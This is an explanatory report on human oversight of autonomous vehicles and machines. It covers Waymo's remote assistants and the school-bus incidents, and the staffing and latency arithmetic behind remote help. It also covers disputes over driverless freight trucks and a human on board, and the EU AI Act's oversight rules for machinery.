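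In November 2025, the Austin school district asked Waymo to stop operating while its buses were running. According to CBS News' *NTSB opens investigation into Waymo robotaxis for improperly passing school buses*, Waymo refused and says its safety record around school buses is better than human drivers'. In *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, the safety engineer Phil Koopman estimates very roughly that Waymo's cars improperly pass school buses perhaps ten times as often as people do. He also asks what evidence should make a company suspend its service or put safety drivers back in the cars. The school district could see the pattern of violations but had no power to make Waymo do either.

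### What seven companies disclosed

Markey, a Democrat from Massachusetts, wrote to Aurora, May Mobility, Motional, Nuro, Tesla, Waymo and Zoox in February 2026, and published his findings on 31 March. None of the companies said how often its assistants intervene. According to TechDaily's *Robotaxi Companies Refuse to Reveal Remote Assistance Usage*, Waymo called the figure confidential and said that requests per mile had "materially reduced". May Mobility argued that companies do not measure the rate in a standard way, so publishing it could mislead.

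Motional disclosed that help with unusual static obstacles made up about 90 per cent of its remote interactions in 2022 and now makes up about 6 per cent. This shows that the car has improved at one task, but not that it needs help less often, because the total number of remote interactions could have risen while this share fell.

How often the cars ask for help matters because even careful assistants make mistakes. Waymo's cars drive more than four million miles a week. If they asked one question every 100 miles, and assistants answered one question in 1,000 wrongly, there would be 40 wrong answers a week, most of them probably harmless. Both rates are invented for illustration.

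Markey's report presents frequent requests for help as a sign that the cars are less autonomous than the companies claim. That may be true, but a car that stops and requests help when its software is uncertain can be safer than one that continues. A low request rate could mean that the software works well or that it fails to request help when it should. How often assistants were wrong, and what the cars did next, would be more useful to know than the request rate. In a letter to NHTSA, the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey (2026) accepts that remote assistants are "not inherently unsafe" and may be an important form of redundancy.

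Unlike the other companies' assistants, Tesla's can drive the cars. They may take direct control at 2 miles an hour or less, or at up to 10 if the driving system grants them access, according to TechSpot's *Tesla admits remote humans can sometimes take control*. Engadget's *Tesla's robotaxis are reportedly remotely driven by humans, sometimes* reports that Tesla told Markey this happens rarely, as the "final escalation maneuver" after everything else has failed.

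The line between advising and driving is less clear than the companies suggest. Waymo says its assistants never drive, but its US-based Event Response Team, which handles crashes, can move a stopped car, according to The Star's *Waymo defends use of remote assistance workers in US robotaxi operations* (2026). Motional's assistants can propose a path, such as two lane changes in a row, and so make most of the decision even though the software still steers.

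### How far a car travels during the delay

Latency is the time a signal takes to travel between the car and the assistant. The table shows how far a car would go during some of the delays in Markey's report, both at Tesla's speed limit for remote driving and at the speed limit on East Oltorf Street.

| Delay | Length | At 10 mph (16 km/h) | At 35 mph (56 km/h) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo, US centres, one way | 0.15 s | 0.7 m | 2.3 m |
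| Waymo, overseas centres, one way | 0.25 s | 1.1 m | 3.9 m |
| Motional, to the assistant and back | 0.38 s | 1.7 m | 5.9 m |
| May Mobility, worst case | 0.5 s | 2.2 m | 7.8 m |
| An assistant who takes five seconds to answer | 5 s | 22 m | 78 m |

The last row is an assumption, but a person who has to look at a picture and think will add far more delay than the network does. Moving a Waymo assistant from the Philippines to Michigan would save about 0.2 seconds on a question and its answer, in which time a car at 35 miles an hour travels roughly three metres. A car driving at normal speed therefore cannot rely on an assistant to avoid a collision, wherever the assistant works.

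The companies seem to accept this. Motional says that most sessions take place while the car is stopped or moving very slowly. Gerardo Interiano (2026), in *Aurora Responses to Request for Information*, writes that Aurora's trucks must remain safe even if no assistant answers, for example by pulling off the freeway.

Other people keep moving after the car stops, so stopping first does not remove the problem entirely. A child who walks at 1.4 metres a second covers seven metres in five seconds, about the width of two lanes. The assistant's answer may no longer be right when the car starts, so the car still has to check the road itself.

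Latency is more dangerous in remote driving than in remote assistance because it delays every steering and braking correction. According to Markey's report, research suggests that a delay of 0.3 seconds can make remote driving dangerous, but nobody has established a similar limit for remote assistance. In 0.3 seconds, a car at 10 miles an hour travels 1.3 metres, enough to hit someone standing close to it. Tesla, the company for which latency matters most, gave neither its average nor its worst-case latency.

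### When many cars ask at once

Waymo had about 70 assistants on duty worldwide at any time in February 2026, for a fleet of 3,000 cars that provided more than 400,000 rides a week, according to its *Advice, not control* (2026). That is about 43 cars for each assistant, compared with about 25 trucks for each controller at Rio Tinto's mine. Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026) gives the same staffing figure, from the company's reply to Markey. Axios describes the assistants as "overseeing" the cars, but Waymo says that they only respond to requests and do not monitor the cars continuously.

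Since Waymo does not publish its request rate, suppose that every second ride produces one request and that each request occupies an assistant for a minute. The load on an ordinary day is then:

1. 400,000 rides a week is about 2,400 an hour.
2. Half of them produce a request, so there are about 1,200 requests an hour, or 20 a minute.
3. At one minute each, they keep an average of 20 assistants busy.

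The number would vary by chance, but it would seldom exceed 35 if the cars ask for help independently. Even if demand doubled during the evening rush, 70 assistants would be plenty. The actual load may be lower. Particle News' *Waymo Discloses Overseas Support for US Robotaxis, Says Humans Don’t Drive* reports that the car resolves most requests before a person responds.

A power cut can cause many driverless cars to request help at the same time. Lung and Carlson (2026) report in *Why are Waymo vehicles failing to stop for school buses?* that Waymo's cars froze and blocked other traffic during a major outage in San Francisco in December 2025 because the traffic lights were out. Waymo said afterwards that its cars can treat a dark signal as a four-way stop but sometimes ask a person to confirm, and that a sudden rush of these requests had created a backlog. It did not say how many requests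 there were.

Suppose 500 cars in one city reach dark traffic lights at about the same time, while 20 assistants are busy with cars elsewhere. The other 50 assistants can answer 50 requests a minute, so the last car gets its answer after ten minutes. After getting an answer, a car drives for two minutes, reaches another dark signal and asks again. Each car would soon get one answer every ten minutes and stand still for eight of those minutes.

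Each car would need one minute of help in every three, so the company would need about 167 assistants for this city alone to avoid a queue. Adding the 20 for other cities brings the total to 187, more than two and a half times the number on duty. The shortage would not show on ordinary days, even over years of operation. A queue could also lead assistants to hurry and give worse answers, much as an alarm flood affects a control room operator.

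Hiring enough remote assistants to cover a rare outage would be expensive. It would usually be better to reduce the number of requests for help. Cars could cross a junction where the traffic lights are out without requesting help if their sensors give them a clear view, and the rest could park out of the way. The company could also take some cars off the road when an outage begins. But each request it eliminates is one fewer chance for a person to catch a mistake, so it needs evidence that the cars handle those junctions well on their own.

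The jams have also become a political problem. After more jams on 4 July 2026, San Francisco's mayor, Daniel Lurie, backed a federal bill on driverless cars that focuses on their encounters with emergency crews, according to *San Francisco is taking its Waymo worries to Washington* (DiFeliciantonio, 2026).

### The assistants' work

Assistants respond to collisions as well as answering questions. After a Waymo car hit a child near a school in Santa Monica in January 2026, an assistant in Novi called the emergency services and later directed the car to the kerb, according to the NTSB. The child had minor injuries. An assistant may therefore answer a question about traffic cones and, in the same shift, have to deal with a pedestrian collision they could not have prevented.

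Working conditions vary considerably between companies, at least by their own accounts. Aurora's assistants are employees in Texas and Pennsylvania who work 12-hour day or night shifts, three or four days a week. They must leave their workstations during breaks and can report fatigue without punishment. May Mobility's reply to Markey describes a working day from 9:45 a.m. to 6 p.m., with a ten-minute break after every 75 minutes of work and half an hour for lunch. This schedule is sensible because attention declines quickly. Aurora's 12-hour shifts look harder to justify, though Aurora does not say in its letter how much of a shift an assistant spends waiting.

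Tesla's assistants are also employees, in Austin and Palo Alto, according to NDTV's *Tesla Admits Remote Human Operators Control Its Self-Driving Cars*. Of the seven companies, only Waymo has assistants overseas. About half of its assistants work in the Philippines, and they need a local driving licence, not an American one. At a Senate hearing, Markey criticised the industry for automating driving jobs while relying on lower-paid workers abroad, according to The Straits Times' *Waymo admits its robotaxis call Filipino ‘response agents’ for help* (2026). Little public information exists on what any of these workers earn. Aurora mentions a bonus, shares and benefits, but no wage.

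This evidence comes almost entirely from the assistants' employers and includes no accounts from the assistants themselves. Nobody seems to have published a survey of their stress, or interviews like the ones Pascoe conducted with mineworkers. Some pressures are still visible in the letters. Motional measures how long its assistants take to connect to a car and resolve a request. Speed matters to a passenger in a blocked lane, but timing the assistants gives them a reason not to check the scene a second time. It is not publicly known whether Waymo used such a measure in Novi.

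Employers also record the work in detail. May Mobility logs every proposal an assistant makes, records the screen and reviews sessions that could have gone better. After a mistake, it turns the event into a training simulation and counsels the assistant. It dismisses people whose errors persist or are severe enough. Aurora says it looks for the causes of an error and may change its software or procedures.

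Such records can help to find a badly designed question, but they make it especially easy to find a person to blame. In Austin, the log would record an assistant's wrong answer, but it would show less clearly who chose the wording, the camera view, or the rule that a single "no" was enough. The assistant could thus end up in a moral crumple zone, with less control than the Uber test operator because the assistant in Novi had no brake pedal.

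The companies' own argument gives assistants some protection from blame. Waymo's chief safety officer, Mauricio Peña, told the Senate that the car "is always in charge" of driving, according to NDTV's *Waymo Reveals Its Driverless Cars Are "Guided" By Remote Workers In Philippines*. If so, the company that built and runs the car is responsible when the car wrongly follows an assistant's advice. Waymo could not consistently blame the assistant for what the car did in Austin.

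### Who is responsible in German and British law

Germany's Road Traffic Act, as amended in 2021, gives the remote human a legal role. It allows driverless vehicles in approved areas if a person acts as technical supervisor. The supervisor does not have to watch constantly, but must be able to deactivate the driving function and approve manoeuvres that the vehicle proposes. When the vehicle requests a decision, the supervisor must assess the situation. An ordinance requires the supervisor to have technical qualifications and a driving licence. The vehicle's keeper must ensure that somebody performs the role, and must take out liability insurance that covers the supervisor.

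The vehicle must be designed to reach a minimal risk condition if it could continue only by breaking traffic law, and it may propose a manoeuvre to the supervisor. It must also refuse any manoeuvre from the supervisor that would endanger people. This would help in Austin only if the vehicle detected the danger, and a car that accepted the "No" might not have detected that it was breaking the law.

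Britain puts the main duties on companies. Under the Automated Vehicles Act 2024, an "authorised self-driving entity" is responsible for how the vehicle drives. If nobody on board has to be ready to take over, a licensed operator must detect problems during the journey and respond to them. One company can hold both roles. The regulator can fine companies or order changes, and withholding safety information can be a crime. The Act is not yet fully in force, and in 2025 the government was aiming for full implementation in the second half of 2027.

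The British approach seems fairer for a case like Austin. The company chooses the question and the image and sets the time pressure, so it should not matter much to the public whether the software or the assistant made the final mistake. German law gives supervisors qualifications and insurance, and perhaps more authority to insist on good working conditions, but it also lets a prosecutor or an employer blame a named person for neglecting a duty. The two approaches could be combined by making the company answerable to the public and giving the assistant a legal right to refuse to answer when the picture is unclear.

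Neither Act limits how many vehicles one person may assist, though Britain could still do so in its operator licences. The United States has no federal standards for remote assistance. In March 2026 the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey (2026) announced a bill that would regulate latency and assistants' locations and qualifications, and would require companies to report on their operations. The announcement did not mention staffing levels. Rules on location and latency would probably have made no difference in Austin, where the assistant was in the same country and the car was waiting, or in San Francisco, where the assistants received more requests from the cars than they could answer.

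## Driverless freight trucks and the dispute over a human on board

A remote assistant can tell a stopped driverless truck how to proceed, but cannot set out warning triangles behind it or look under the trailer for smoke, as the driver of an ordinary truck does. American unions and some state legislators therefore want the law to require a person in the cab of every heavy truck. The companies that build driverless trucks reply that this person would add little safety and cancel most of the commercial benefit.

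### A small business with large plans

Aurora's trucks began carrying freight between Dallas and Houston in April 2025. In February 2026, the company announced ten routes, apparently five pairs of cities counted in both directions (Aurora, 2026). The longest runs about 1,000 miles between Fort Worth and Phoenix. Aurora says the carrier Value Truck plans to use the system on long routes such as Dallas to Laredo and let its own drivers concentrate on local freight.

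Aurora's fleet of self-driving trucks is still tiny. Hayek (2026), in *US Grants Safety Feature Exemption For Self-Driving Trucks*, counts around 20 on the road in October 2026 and says the company was aiming for 200 by the end of the year. It will almost certainly miss that target. According to *Aurora Innovation Aktie* (2026), a German article for investors, Aurora had just over 20 trucks in early December and planned to add 20 a week, which would bring it to about 100 by the end of the year. In the third quarter, it had revenue of $3 million and lost $234 million, according to RTTNews' *Aurora Innovation, Inc. Q3 Loss Widens* (2026).

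CCJ's *Trucking news and briefs for Thursday, April 16, 2026* (2026) reports that Aurora had 109 heavy trucks in April. Most must have been test trucks with people at the wheel, although some later coverage called all of them driverless.

Another developer, Kodiak, still had a safety observer in its trucks between Dallas and Houston in September. The company said the observer no longer needed to take control and would be removed by the end of 2026 (Heavy Duty Trucking, *Kodiak Targets Dallas–Houston for Driverless Trucks*, 2026). On 1 December, Fisher still described Kodiak as close to launching driverless trucks on highways (*Inside Kodiak AI’s push toward driverless long-haul freight*, 2026).

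### Aurora's observer

In May 2025, a few weeks after the launch, Aurora put a person back in the driver's seat. The truck maker Paccar had asked for this because its vehicle contained prototype parts. Aurora said that safety did not require the change. The observer would not drive, it said, and the software would remain responsible for the whole trip, including pulling over if something failed.

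Aurora still called these trips driverless. By October 2025 it had reported more than 100,000 driverless miles and had five trucks in regular service, according to Land Line's *Driverless trucks surpass 100,000 miles in Texas* (2025). It did not expect to haul freight without a "partner-requested observer" until 2026, the article said. The term "driverless" is defensible because the software did the driving, but an observer with working pedals can brake even if the job doesn't include driving, so these miles are weak evidence about trucks with an empty cab.

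The observer's purpose is unclear. Paccar was worried about parts of the truck, and someone told not to drive can do little about a failing part except perhaps notice it. After a crash, however, people would certainly have asked why the person in the driver's seat had not braked, and an observer with no clear duty is easy to blame.

Aurora's solution was to use another manufacturer's truck. FreightWaves' *Aurora expands driverless routes to El Paso* (2025) describes a planned fleet of International trucks that would run without an observer. Aurora launched its second-generation driverless trucks in July 2026, according to FleetOwner's *Aurora launches second-generation driverless trucks to expand autonomous freight* (2026). The company does not seem to have published how many miles its trucks have driven with nobody inside since then.

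### California's rules and the Teamsters' suit

Until April 2026, California was the only state that prohibited large self-driving vehicles. That month its Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) adopted rules that let companies apply for permits to test and deploy driverless trucks over 10,000 pounds (4.5 tonnes). The DMV's 2025 drafts required companies to test with a safety driver, then without one, before deploying commercially. Companies also had to log 500,000 test miles with heavy trucks before moving to the next stage. The drafts added qualifications for remote staff and required companies to report events such as system failures and stranded vehicles. The adopted rules may differ in detail from these drafts.

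Teamsters California, part of the union that represents many truck drivers, sued the DMV and other state agencies on 5 August 2026. It wants the court to stop the DMV from enforcing California's self-driving truck rules and to declare that the state adopted them improperly (DiFeliciantonio, 2026, *Teamsters sue California over self-driving truck rules*). The court does not appear to have ruled yet.

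The union's public statements are largely about dangerous trucks, but its legal argument is economic. It says the DMV skipped a Standardized Regulatory Impact Assessment, a study California requires when a regulation is likely to have an economic impact of more than $50 million in a year. The number of jobs at stake matters legally because a larger economic impact makes it harder for the state to argue that it did not need the study.

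*Teamsters built union on innovation but now they're suing to stop it* (2026), an opinion piece from the R Street Institute, a think tank that favours light regulation, concedes that the procedural complaint may have merit. It objects that the union wants the rules repealed and has not asked for the missing study. This is a fair criticism of the union's motives, but courts often cancel a rule they find invalid and leave the agency to start again. A union victory would therefore probably delay driverless trucks in California without deciding whether they need a person on board.

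R Street attributes to the union an estimate of more than 200,000 jobs at risk, while *The California Teamsters union is suing the state over self-driving trucks* (Bonk, 2026) gives about 400,000. Job losses on either scale would take a long time. Aurora hopes to have 30,000 trucks by 2030. If each covered 225,000 miles a year and a human driver covers about 100,000, they would do the work of 67,500 drivers nationwide. Other companies' trucks would add to this total, but Aurora is far behind its own targets.

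### What a person on board would have to do

Several other states have considered requiring a person in the truck. The table combines two Land Line reports from early 2026, *Self-driving trucks roll back into statehouse fights* and *Lawmakers scramble as driverless truck debate reignites*, with Hayek's account of Nevada and a statement from Teamsters Local 455 (2026) on Colorado.

| State | Trucks covered | Person required | Last reported stage |
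|---|---|---|---|
| Nevada | Over 26,000 lb (11.8 t) | Trained safety operator behind the wheel | Passed the Senate, failed in the Assembly |
| Colorado | Over 26,000 lb | Human operator | Proposed referendum before lawmakers, March 2026 |
| Kentucky | Over 62,000 lb (28 t) | Any human on board | Law due to lapse after July 2026 |
| Minnesota | Commercial trucks | Licensed operator in the driver's seat, actively monitoring | In committee, March 2026 |
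| New York | Over 10,000 lb | Licensed driver on board | In committee, February 2026 |
| Florida | Commercial vehicles | Licensed operator inside | Bill introduced, 2026 |
| Alabama | Oversize or overweight loads that need a permit | Human driver on board | Passed the Senate, March 2026 |

In 2025, Colorado's legislature passed a bill to require human operators, but Governor Jared Polis vetoed it. House Bill 26-1286 would put the question to voters in a referendum. The Teamsters said it would be the country's first statewide ballot question on autonomous vehicles.

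These measures require different kinds of worker. Minnesota's bills describe a monitor who watches the steering, braking and lane changes throughout the trip. A monitor might prevent some crashes but would be limited to an ordinary driver's hours. Kentucky's law requires only that someone be on board, and that person could presumably sleep in the berth until the truck broke down. Such an attendant could deal with a fire or a loose load but would prevent few crashes.

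According to Land Line's *Autonomous trucks are hitting the road. Are the laws ready?*, Ohio's House Bill 1034 would allow a truck to run with no one on board, but would require any human driver inside to watch the road and be ready to take over immediately. An observer like Aurora's would therefore have these duties, even though the bill would not require an observer at all. The bill's backers expected to reintroduce it in early 2027.

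### The federal bill

A federal law could end the argument between the states. In early 2026, Representatives Bob Latta, a Republican, and Debbie Dingell, a Democrat, released a draft of the SELF DRIVE Act. FreightWaves' *2026 AV bill a game changer for heavy trucking* (2026) explains that the bill would override state restrictions on autonomous vehicles. It would also prevent regulators from requiring manual controls in vehicles that carry only goods, so a truck could have no steering wheel or cab.

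According to fakti.bg's *The future of trucks looks like this* (2026), Humble Robotics has shown a driverless truck without a cab, meant for short routes between ports, warehouses and rail terminals, but does not expect customer trials until 2027. A rule requiring a human on board would effectively ban such a truck.

Supporters hoped to attach the draft to the highway bill, which Congress had to renew by 30 September. In July, the chair of the House transport committee said the bill would not reach the floor until after the August recess (Ogozalek 2026, *Graves*). In November, Land Line still described a patchwork of state laws with no clear national safety rules, so the override had evidently not become law.

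### The case for someone in the cab

The best safety argument for keeping a human on board is that someone can deal with problems after the truck stops. Even when the software works correctly, it may leave a 36-tonne truck on the shoulder of a motorway, perhaps with a hot brake or a shifting load. A driver can use a fire extinguisher, tell the fire crew what is in the trailer and close a lane with flares. Remote staff can call for help, but in West Texas it may take an hour to arrive. Federal rules also require drivers to check their cargo within the first 50 miles and again at intervals, because straps loosen as the load settles.

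The most concrete dispute has been over warning triangles. When a truck stops on a highway, its driver must put out three warning devices within ten minutes: one about 10 feet from the truck, one 100 feet behind it and one 100 feet ahead. In December 2024, FMCSA, the federal agency that regulates truck safety, refused to let Waymo and Aurora use flashing beacons on the cab instead (FMCSA, 2024). Aurora sued, and in October 2025 the agency granted a three-month waiver, which it then renewed. In October 2026, it granted a five-year exemption to any company that has Level 4 trucks and notifies the agency in advance.

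The Owner-Operator Independent Drivers Association (OOIDA), which represents self-employed truckers, objects that a beacon is little use when the truck is on its side or the lights have failed. Land Line's *FMCSA exemption gives driverless trucks a green light* (2026) reports FMCSA's reply that triangles also fall over, and that drivers misplace them or are too badly hurt to place them. The agency says it has no data showing that beacons fail more often.

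There is very little data on the beacons. In its first three months under the waiver, Aurora reported no crashes involving them, but it had used them for less than ten hours in total. Near a bend or the top of a hill, a driver must put the rear triangle up to 500 feet back so that traffic sees it before the truck. At 70 miles an hour, this gives a motorist about five seconds of extra warning. A beacon on the cab does not come into view before the truck does, so it cannot give this extra warning unless it is bright enough to notice indirectly.

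A van driver, Kostas Giannoulias, has challenged the earlier waivers in a federal appeals court. On 5 October the court refused to suspend the waiver while it considers the case. He then asked the court to reconsider, alleging that an Aurora employee had given him internal documents about operations and employee safety. Aurora asked the court to seal the material, so people outside the case cannot yet assess it.

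### The case for an empty cab

The companies' best safety argument is that a human monitor is a poor safeguard. The Tempe crash showed how badly someone can watch a machine that rarely needs help, and a night on a straight motorway gives a monitor even less to do. Drivers also fall asleep despite the rules on their hours, which software does not do. Truck driving accounts for more deaths at work than any other American occupation, and, as in the mines, taking the driver out of the vehicle protects that person in a crash.

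Aurora says that beacons keep people off the shoulder, where passing traffic could hit them. Beacons do save someone from having to put out warning triangles there, but somebody still has to come and repair the truck. People may well spend less time on the shoulder, though the reduction would be smaller than the company implies.

The cost argument depends mainly on how many hours a truck can run. According to 24tv, a Ukrainian news site that summarises reporting by TechCrunch, Kodiak will charge one customer 97 cents a mile for its system. A human driver in the southern states costs 90 to 92 cents a mile, including taxes and related expenses. The customer pays slightly more because the truck can keep going, averaging 225,000 miles a year. That is about 616 miles every day, or about ten hours at 60 miles an hour. A driver may legally drive for 11 hours in a day, but weekly limits prevent anyone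 from doing so all year.

Federal rules also require ten hours off between those driving periods. At 60 miles an hour, the 1,000 miles from Fort Worth to Phoenix take 16.7 hours. A single driver needs about 27 hours with rest, so the software saves roughly 40 per cent of that time. Aurora claims it can cut transit times "nearly in half".

A law that requires a licensed monitor would remove this advantage, because the truck would have to stop when the monitor's hours ran out. It would also raise the cost to $1.88 a mile (91 cents for the driver plus 97 cents for the system), about twice the cost of a driver alone. Few companies would buy the system on those terms, so such a bill is close to a ban, and legislators should judge it as one. An attendant who may sleep on board would keep the time advantage, but the company would still have to pay a wage.

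### Safety claims and job claims

Both sides mix arguments about safety with arguments about jobs. According to *Autonomous truck deployment prompts pushback as states write rules* (Jenkins, 2026), the industry says driverless trucks would save lives and ease a shortage of drivers, while critics say they are dangerous and would eliminate jobs. A shortage of drivers would not make an unsafe truck acceptable, and drivers who lost their jobs would still need another income even if crash rates fell.

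The right remedy depends on whether the aim is safety or employment. If it is safety, the law should say what the person on board must do and allow other arrangements that do it as well, such as a repair crew within a set distance of every route. If it is employment, there is no particular reason to keep a worker in the truck with nothing to do, and a levy on driverless miles could pay for retraining or early retirement. Unions may reasonably doubt that legislators would pass such a levy, which could be why they prefer a rule that protects existing jobs directly.

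Jacob Hummel, president of the Missouri AFL-CIO, a union federation, told legislators that a state bill would name the automated system as the "driver", which would remove the need for a licensed operator and weaken protections that depend on being the driver. The maintenance and yard workers who remain around the truck would not automatically get those protections.

Value Truck's plan to move its drivers to local work is plausible while freight is growing and the driverless fleet is small. It is weak evidence of what would happen if thousands of driverless trucks took over the long routes at once.

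### How many miles a comparison would need

Driverless trucks have driven too few miles for crash records to settle the safety dispute. Large trucks in the United States have roughly 5,000 fatal crashes a year over about 330 billion miles, or 1.5 per 100 million miles. In its first three months under the waiver, Aurora reported more than 500,000 miles with 34 trucks, some of them presumably with a driver. Over that distance, trucks as dangerous as ordinary ones would average 0.0075 fatal crashes and have a more than 99% chance of having none.

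Suppose that driverless trucks never have a fatal crash. If their true rate r were the same as that of ordinary trucks, the probability of covering n miles without one would be

P = e^(−rn)

For this to fall to 5 per cent, rn must be about 3. The trucks would therefore need

n = 3 ÷ (1.5 ÷ 100,000,000) = 200 million miles

before anyone could be 95 per cent confident that they were safer.

Even very safe driverless trucks are unlikely to go that long without a fatal crash. Suppose their fatal crash rate is half that of ordinary trucks. Over 1.4 billion miles, ordinary trucks would have 21 fatal crashes on average, and would have 13 or fewer less than 5 per cent of the time. A count of 13 or fewer would therefore be convincing evidence that the driverless trucks are safer. They would average 10.5 fatal crashes and would have 13 or fewer about four times out of five. If they were only 20 per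 cent safer, they would need about 9 billion miles to have the same chance of producing convincing evidence.

The table shows how long this would take if each truck covered 225,000 miles a year.

| What the trucks have to show | Miles | 20 trucks | 200 trucks | 30,000 trucks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No fatal crash at all | 200 million | 44 years | 4.4 years | 11 days |
| Half the ordinary rate | 1.4 billion | 311 years | 31 years | 2.5 months |
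| 20 per cent below it | 9 billion | 2,000 years | 200 years | 16 months |

Only a very large fleet could quickly produce proof that driverless trucks are safe, so regulators will have to decide whether to allow one before they have that proof. The 500,000 test miles in California's draft requirement can reveal frequent faults but provide almost no evidence about fatal crashes.

The required distances are probably longer than the table shows. Aurora's trucks drive mostly on motorways, where fatal crashes are rarer per mile than on other roads, so 1.5 is too lenient a standard. If the right figure were half that, every distance in the table would double. Bad weather also constrained the company's Texas operations about 40 per cent of the time in 2025, and human drivers were presumably working on many of those days. Software updates further complicate the test because the trucks will not behave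 exactly the same at the end as they did at the start.

Crashes that injure someone are more than twenty times as common as fatal ones, so a comparison of driverless and human-driven trucks based on injury crashes needs less than a twentieth of the miles and can be made sooner. It would not show whether rare software failures are unusually deadly, for example because a truck fails to brake at all.

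Any comparison also needs accurate figures for both crashes and miles. A federal order from 2021 requires companies to report crashes but not mileage, so OOIDA goes too far in calling federal reporting "mostly voluntary". The SELF DRIVE draft would require quarterly mileage reports and create a national crash database. It would also stop states from demanding crash reports that the database already covers, so states would depend on the federal definition of a reportable crash.

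The exemption for beacons has a similar gap. Companies must report crashes that happen while the beacons are on or should have been on, but the agency would also need to know how many hours the trucks spent on the shoulder to calculate the risk of a crash.

### The people around the truck

A truck with no one in its cab can still hit people nearby. Aurora has begun supervised deliveries to customers' sites, including a sand mine in Texas. At such sites, the truck shares a yard with forklifts and people on foot, who are used to making eye contact with a driver or shouting.

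Loading is the riskiest moment for warehouse workers. If a truck pulls away from the dock while a forklift is still in the trailer, the forklift can fall into the gap. A warehouse can now guard against this by holding the driver's keys until loading is finished. A driverless truck needs an equivalent that the person inside the trailer controls, such as a wheel lock that must be released before the truck gets permission to depart. Humble Robotics describes a route between two warehouses that its truck could repeat up to 40 times a day. At that rate, a mistake that happens once in 10,000 departures would happen about every eight months, even if forklifts entered the trailer at only one of the warehouses.

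Technicians sent to a stopped truck face the same problem as the mineworkers who tried to board theirs. They need to know whether it has broken down or is only waiting for a signal, and they need an outside switch that remote staff cannot override. Police officers and firefighters need both even more, because they may never have seen the model before. Ohio's bill would require companies to have plans for dealing with the police, but a plan kept in an office does little to help an officer at the roadside tell whether the truck is about to move.

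Roadside workers may also see dangers that nobody in the company's control room can. *Too Fast, Too Risky*, by Seyfarth, a law firm that advises employers, describes *Stein v. Transdev*. Stein, who provided roadside assistance for autonomous vehicles other than trucks, came upon an illegal street takeover in Los Angeles, with cars spinning in the junction and fireworks going off. He photographed it and texted his supervisor about the hazard. His employer dismissed him for using a mobile phone and leaving a vehicle on an active road. A federal court held that a jury could regard the same conduct as protected safety reporting. Stein said he had asked a colleague to report the incident, and that the colleague refused or delayed but kept his job.

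## European rules on human oversight of machinery

American states are arguing about whether a person must be in the truck. The European Union has gone further into what a person who oversees a machine must be able to see and do. Two laws matter most for industry. The AI Act of 2024 covers AI systems of many kinds, and the Machinery Regulation of 2023 covers the design of machines from circular saws to driverless forklifts. An amending law of July 2026, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, changed how the two fit together. (Cars and lorries approved for the road, trains and ships fall under other laws.)

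### What an overseer must be able to do

Article 14 of the AI Act applies to systems that the Act classifies as high-risk. The provider, meaning the company that develops the system or sells it under its own name, must design it so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the overseers must be able to:

1. understand what the system can and cannot do, and monitor it well enough to notice faults and unexpected behaviour
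2. remain aware that people tend to rely too much on such systems, which the Act calls automation bias
3. interpret the system's output correctly
4. decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output
5. intervene, or stop the system with a button or similar procedure that brings it to a halt in a safe state.

The requirement to remain aware of over-reliance is modest. A provider can explain automation bias in a training course, but trainees may still become complacent. The stop requirement is stricter because the machine must end up in a safe state, so a walking humanoid that falls over when it loses power would not meet it.

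Most of the list concerns what Sterz and colleagues call causal power and epistemic access, and none of it mentions time. A stop button satisfies the wording even if the overseer takes three seconds to press it and the machine can hit somebody in one, unless a regulator decides that such oversight is not "effective".

Article 26 sets out the duties of the organisation that uses the system, which the Act calls the deployer. The deployer must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and give them the support they need. It must also follow the provider's instructions and keep the system's logs for at least six months. If the system may be dangerous, the deployer must suspend its use and notify the provider and the authorities. An employer must also inform affected workers and their representatives before using a high-risk system at work.

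The requirement that overseers have authority could make a difference, because a stop button is of little use to someone who has to answer to managers for pressing it, as some Amazon workers do.

### When an industrial system is high-risk

A system can be high-risk because of its use. According to Sharma and Pursiainen, the Act's list of such uses includes safety components in road traffic, digital infrastructure and the supply of water, gas, heating and electricity. The list also includes software that allocates work based on people's behaviour, or monitors and evaluates their performance. Software like Amazon's, which ranks workers by speed, would probably count as high-risk.

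A system can also be high-risk because of the product it belongs to. For this to apply, the AI must be a safety component of a regulated product (or be such a product itself), and the law must require an independent body to assess the product for risks to health and safety.

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the omnibus law, narrowed the meaning of "safety component". A component now counts if its purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to people or property, or if its failure would endanger them. Software does not count if it is used only for convenience, efficiency or automation unrelated to safety.

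If a forklift uses a neural network to recognise people and stop for them, the network is clearly a safety component. It probably is not one if it only plans the route and a conventional laser scanner stops the truck independently, provided the scanner covers every danger a bad route could create. The manufacturer can therefore avoid the extra rules by keeping the protection out of the learned software. This incentive is sensible because conventional safety functions are easier for engineers to assess.

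The condition about independent assessment is less clear. The Machinery Regulation, *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), puts machine learning on its strictest list only if it performs a safety function and has "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour". The regulation does not define this phrase. It surely covers a network that keeps learning in the factory, but it may not cover one that the manufacturer trained and then froze, even though a frozen network can fail to recognise a person just as badly.

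An official guide might settle the question, but it was still in preparation in April 2026, with AI among its topics, according to draft minutes from the EU's expert group on machinery, MEG (2026). Participants asked whether the guide could impose binding requirements or would only offer advice.

### What the omnibus changed

The AI Act sorts regulated products into two groups. For the first, which still includes lifts and pressure equipment, the Act applies alongside the product's own safety law. For the second, only a few of the Act's articles apply directly, and the remaining requirements have to come from the product's own safety law. The omnibus moved machinery from the first group to the second.

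*Machinery Regulation 2023/1230*, by EUROGIP, a French body that studies workplace risks and insurance, links the change to the aim of avoiding overlapping and inconsistent rules. A paper for the Northern Ireland Assembly reports that industry has welcomed it.

The omnibus left the wording of Articles 14 and 26 unchanged, but neither article now applies directly to high-risk AI that falls under the product route because of machinery. The European Commission must instead add AI requirements to the Machinery Regulation. Under the amending text, these must reflect the "relevant" requirements of the part of the AI Act that contains Article 14, and the Act's rules on quality management, logs, monitoring after sale and reporting serious incidents. The text does not list Article 26 among the provisions they must reflect.

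| Date | What starts to apply | Previous date |
|---|---|---|
| 20 January 2027 | Machinery Regulation | Unchanged |
| 2 December 2027 | AI Act duties for high-risk uses, such as monitoring workers | 2 August 2026 |
| 2 August 2028 | AI Act duties for high-risk AI in products; for machinery, the Commission's new requirements, at the latest | 2 August 2027 |

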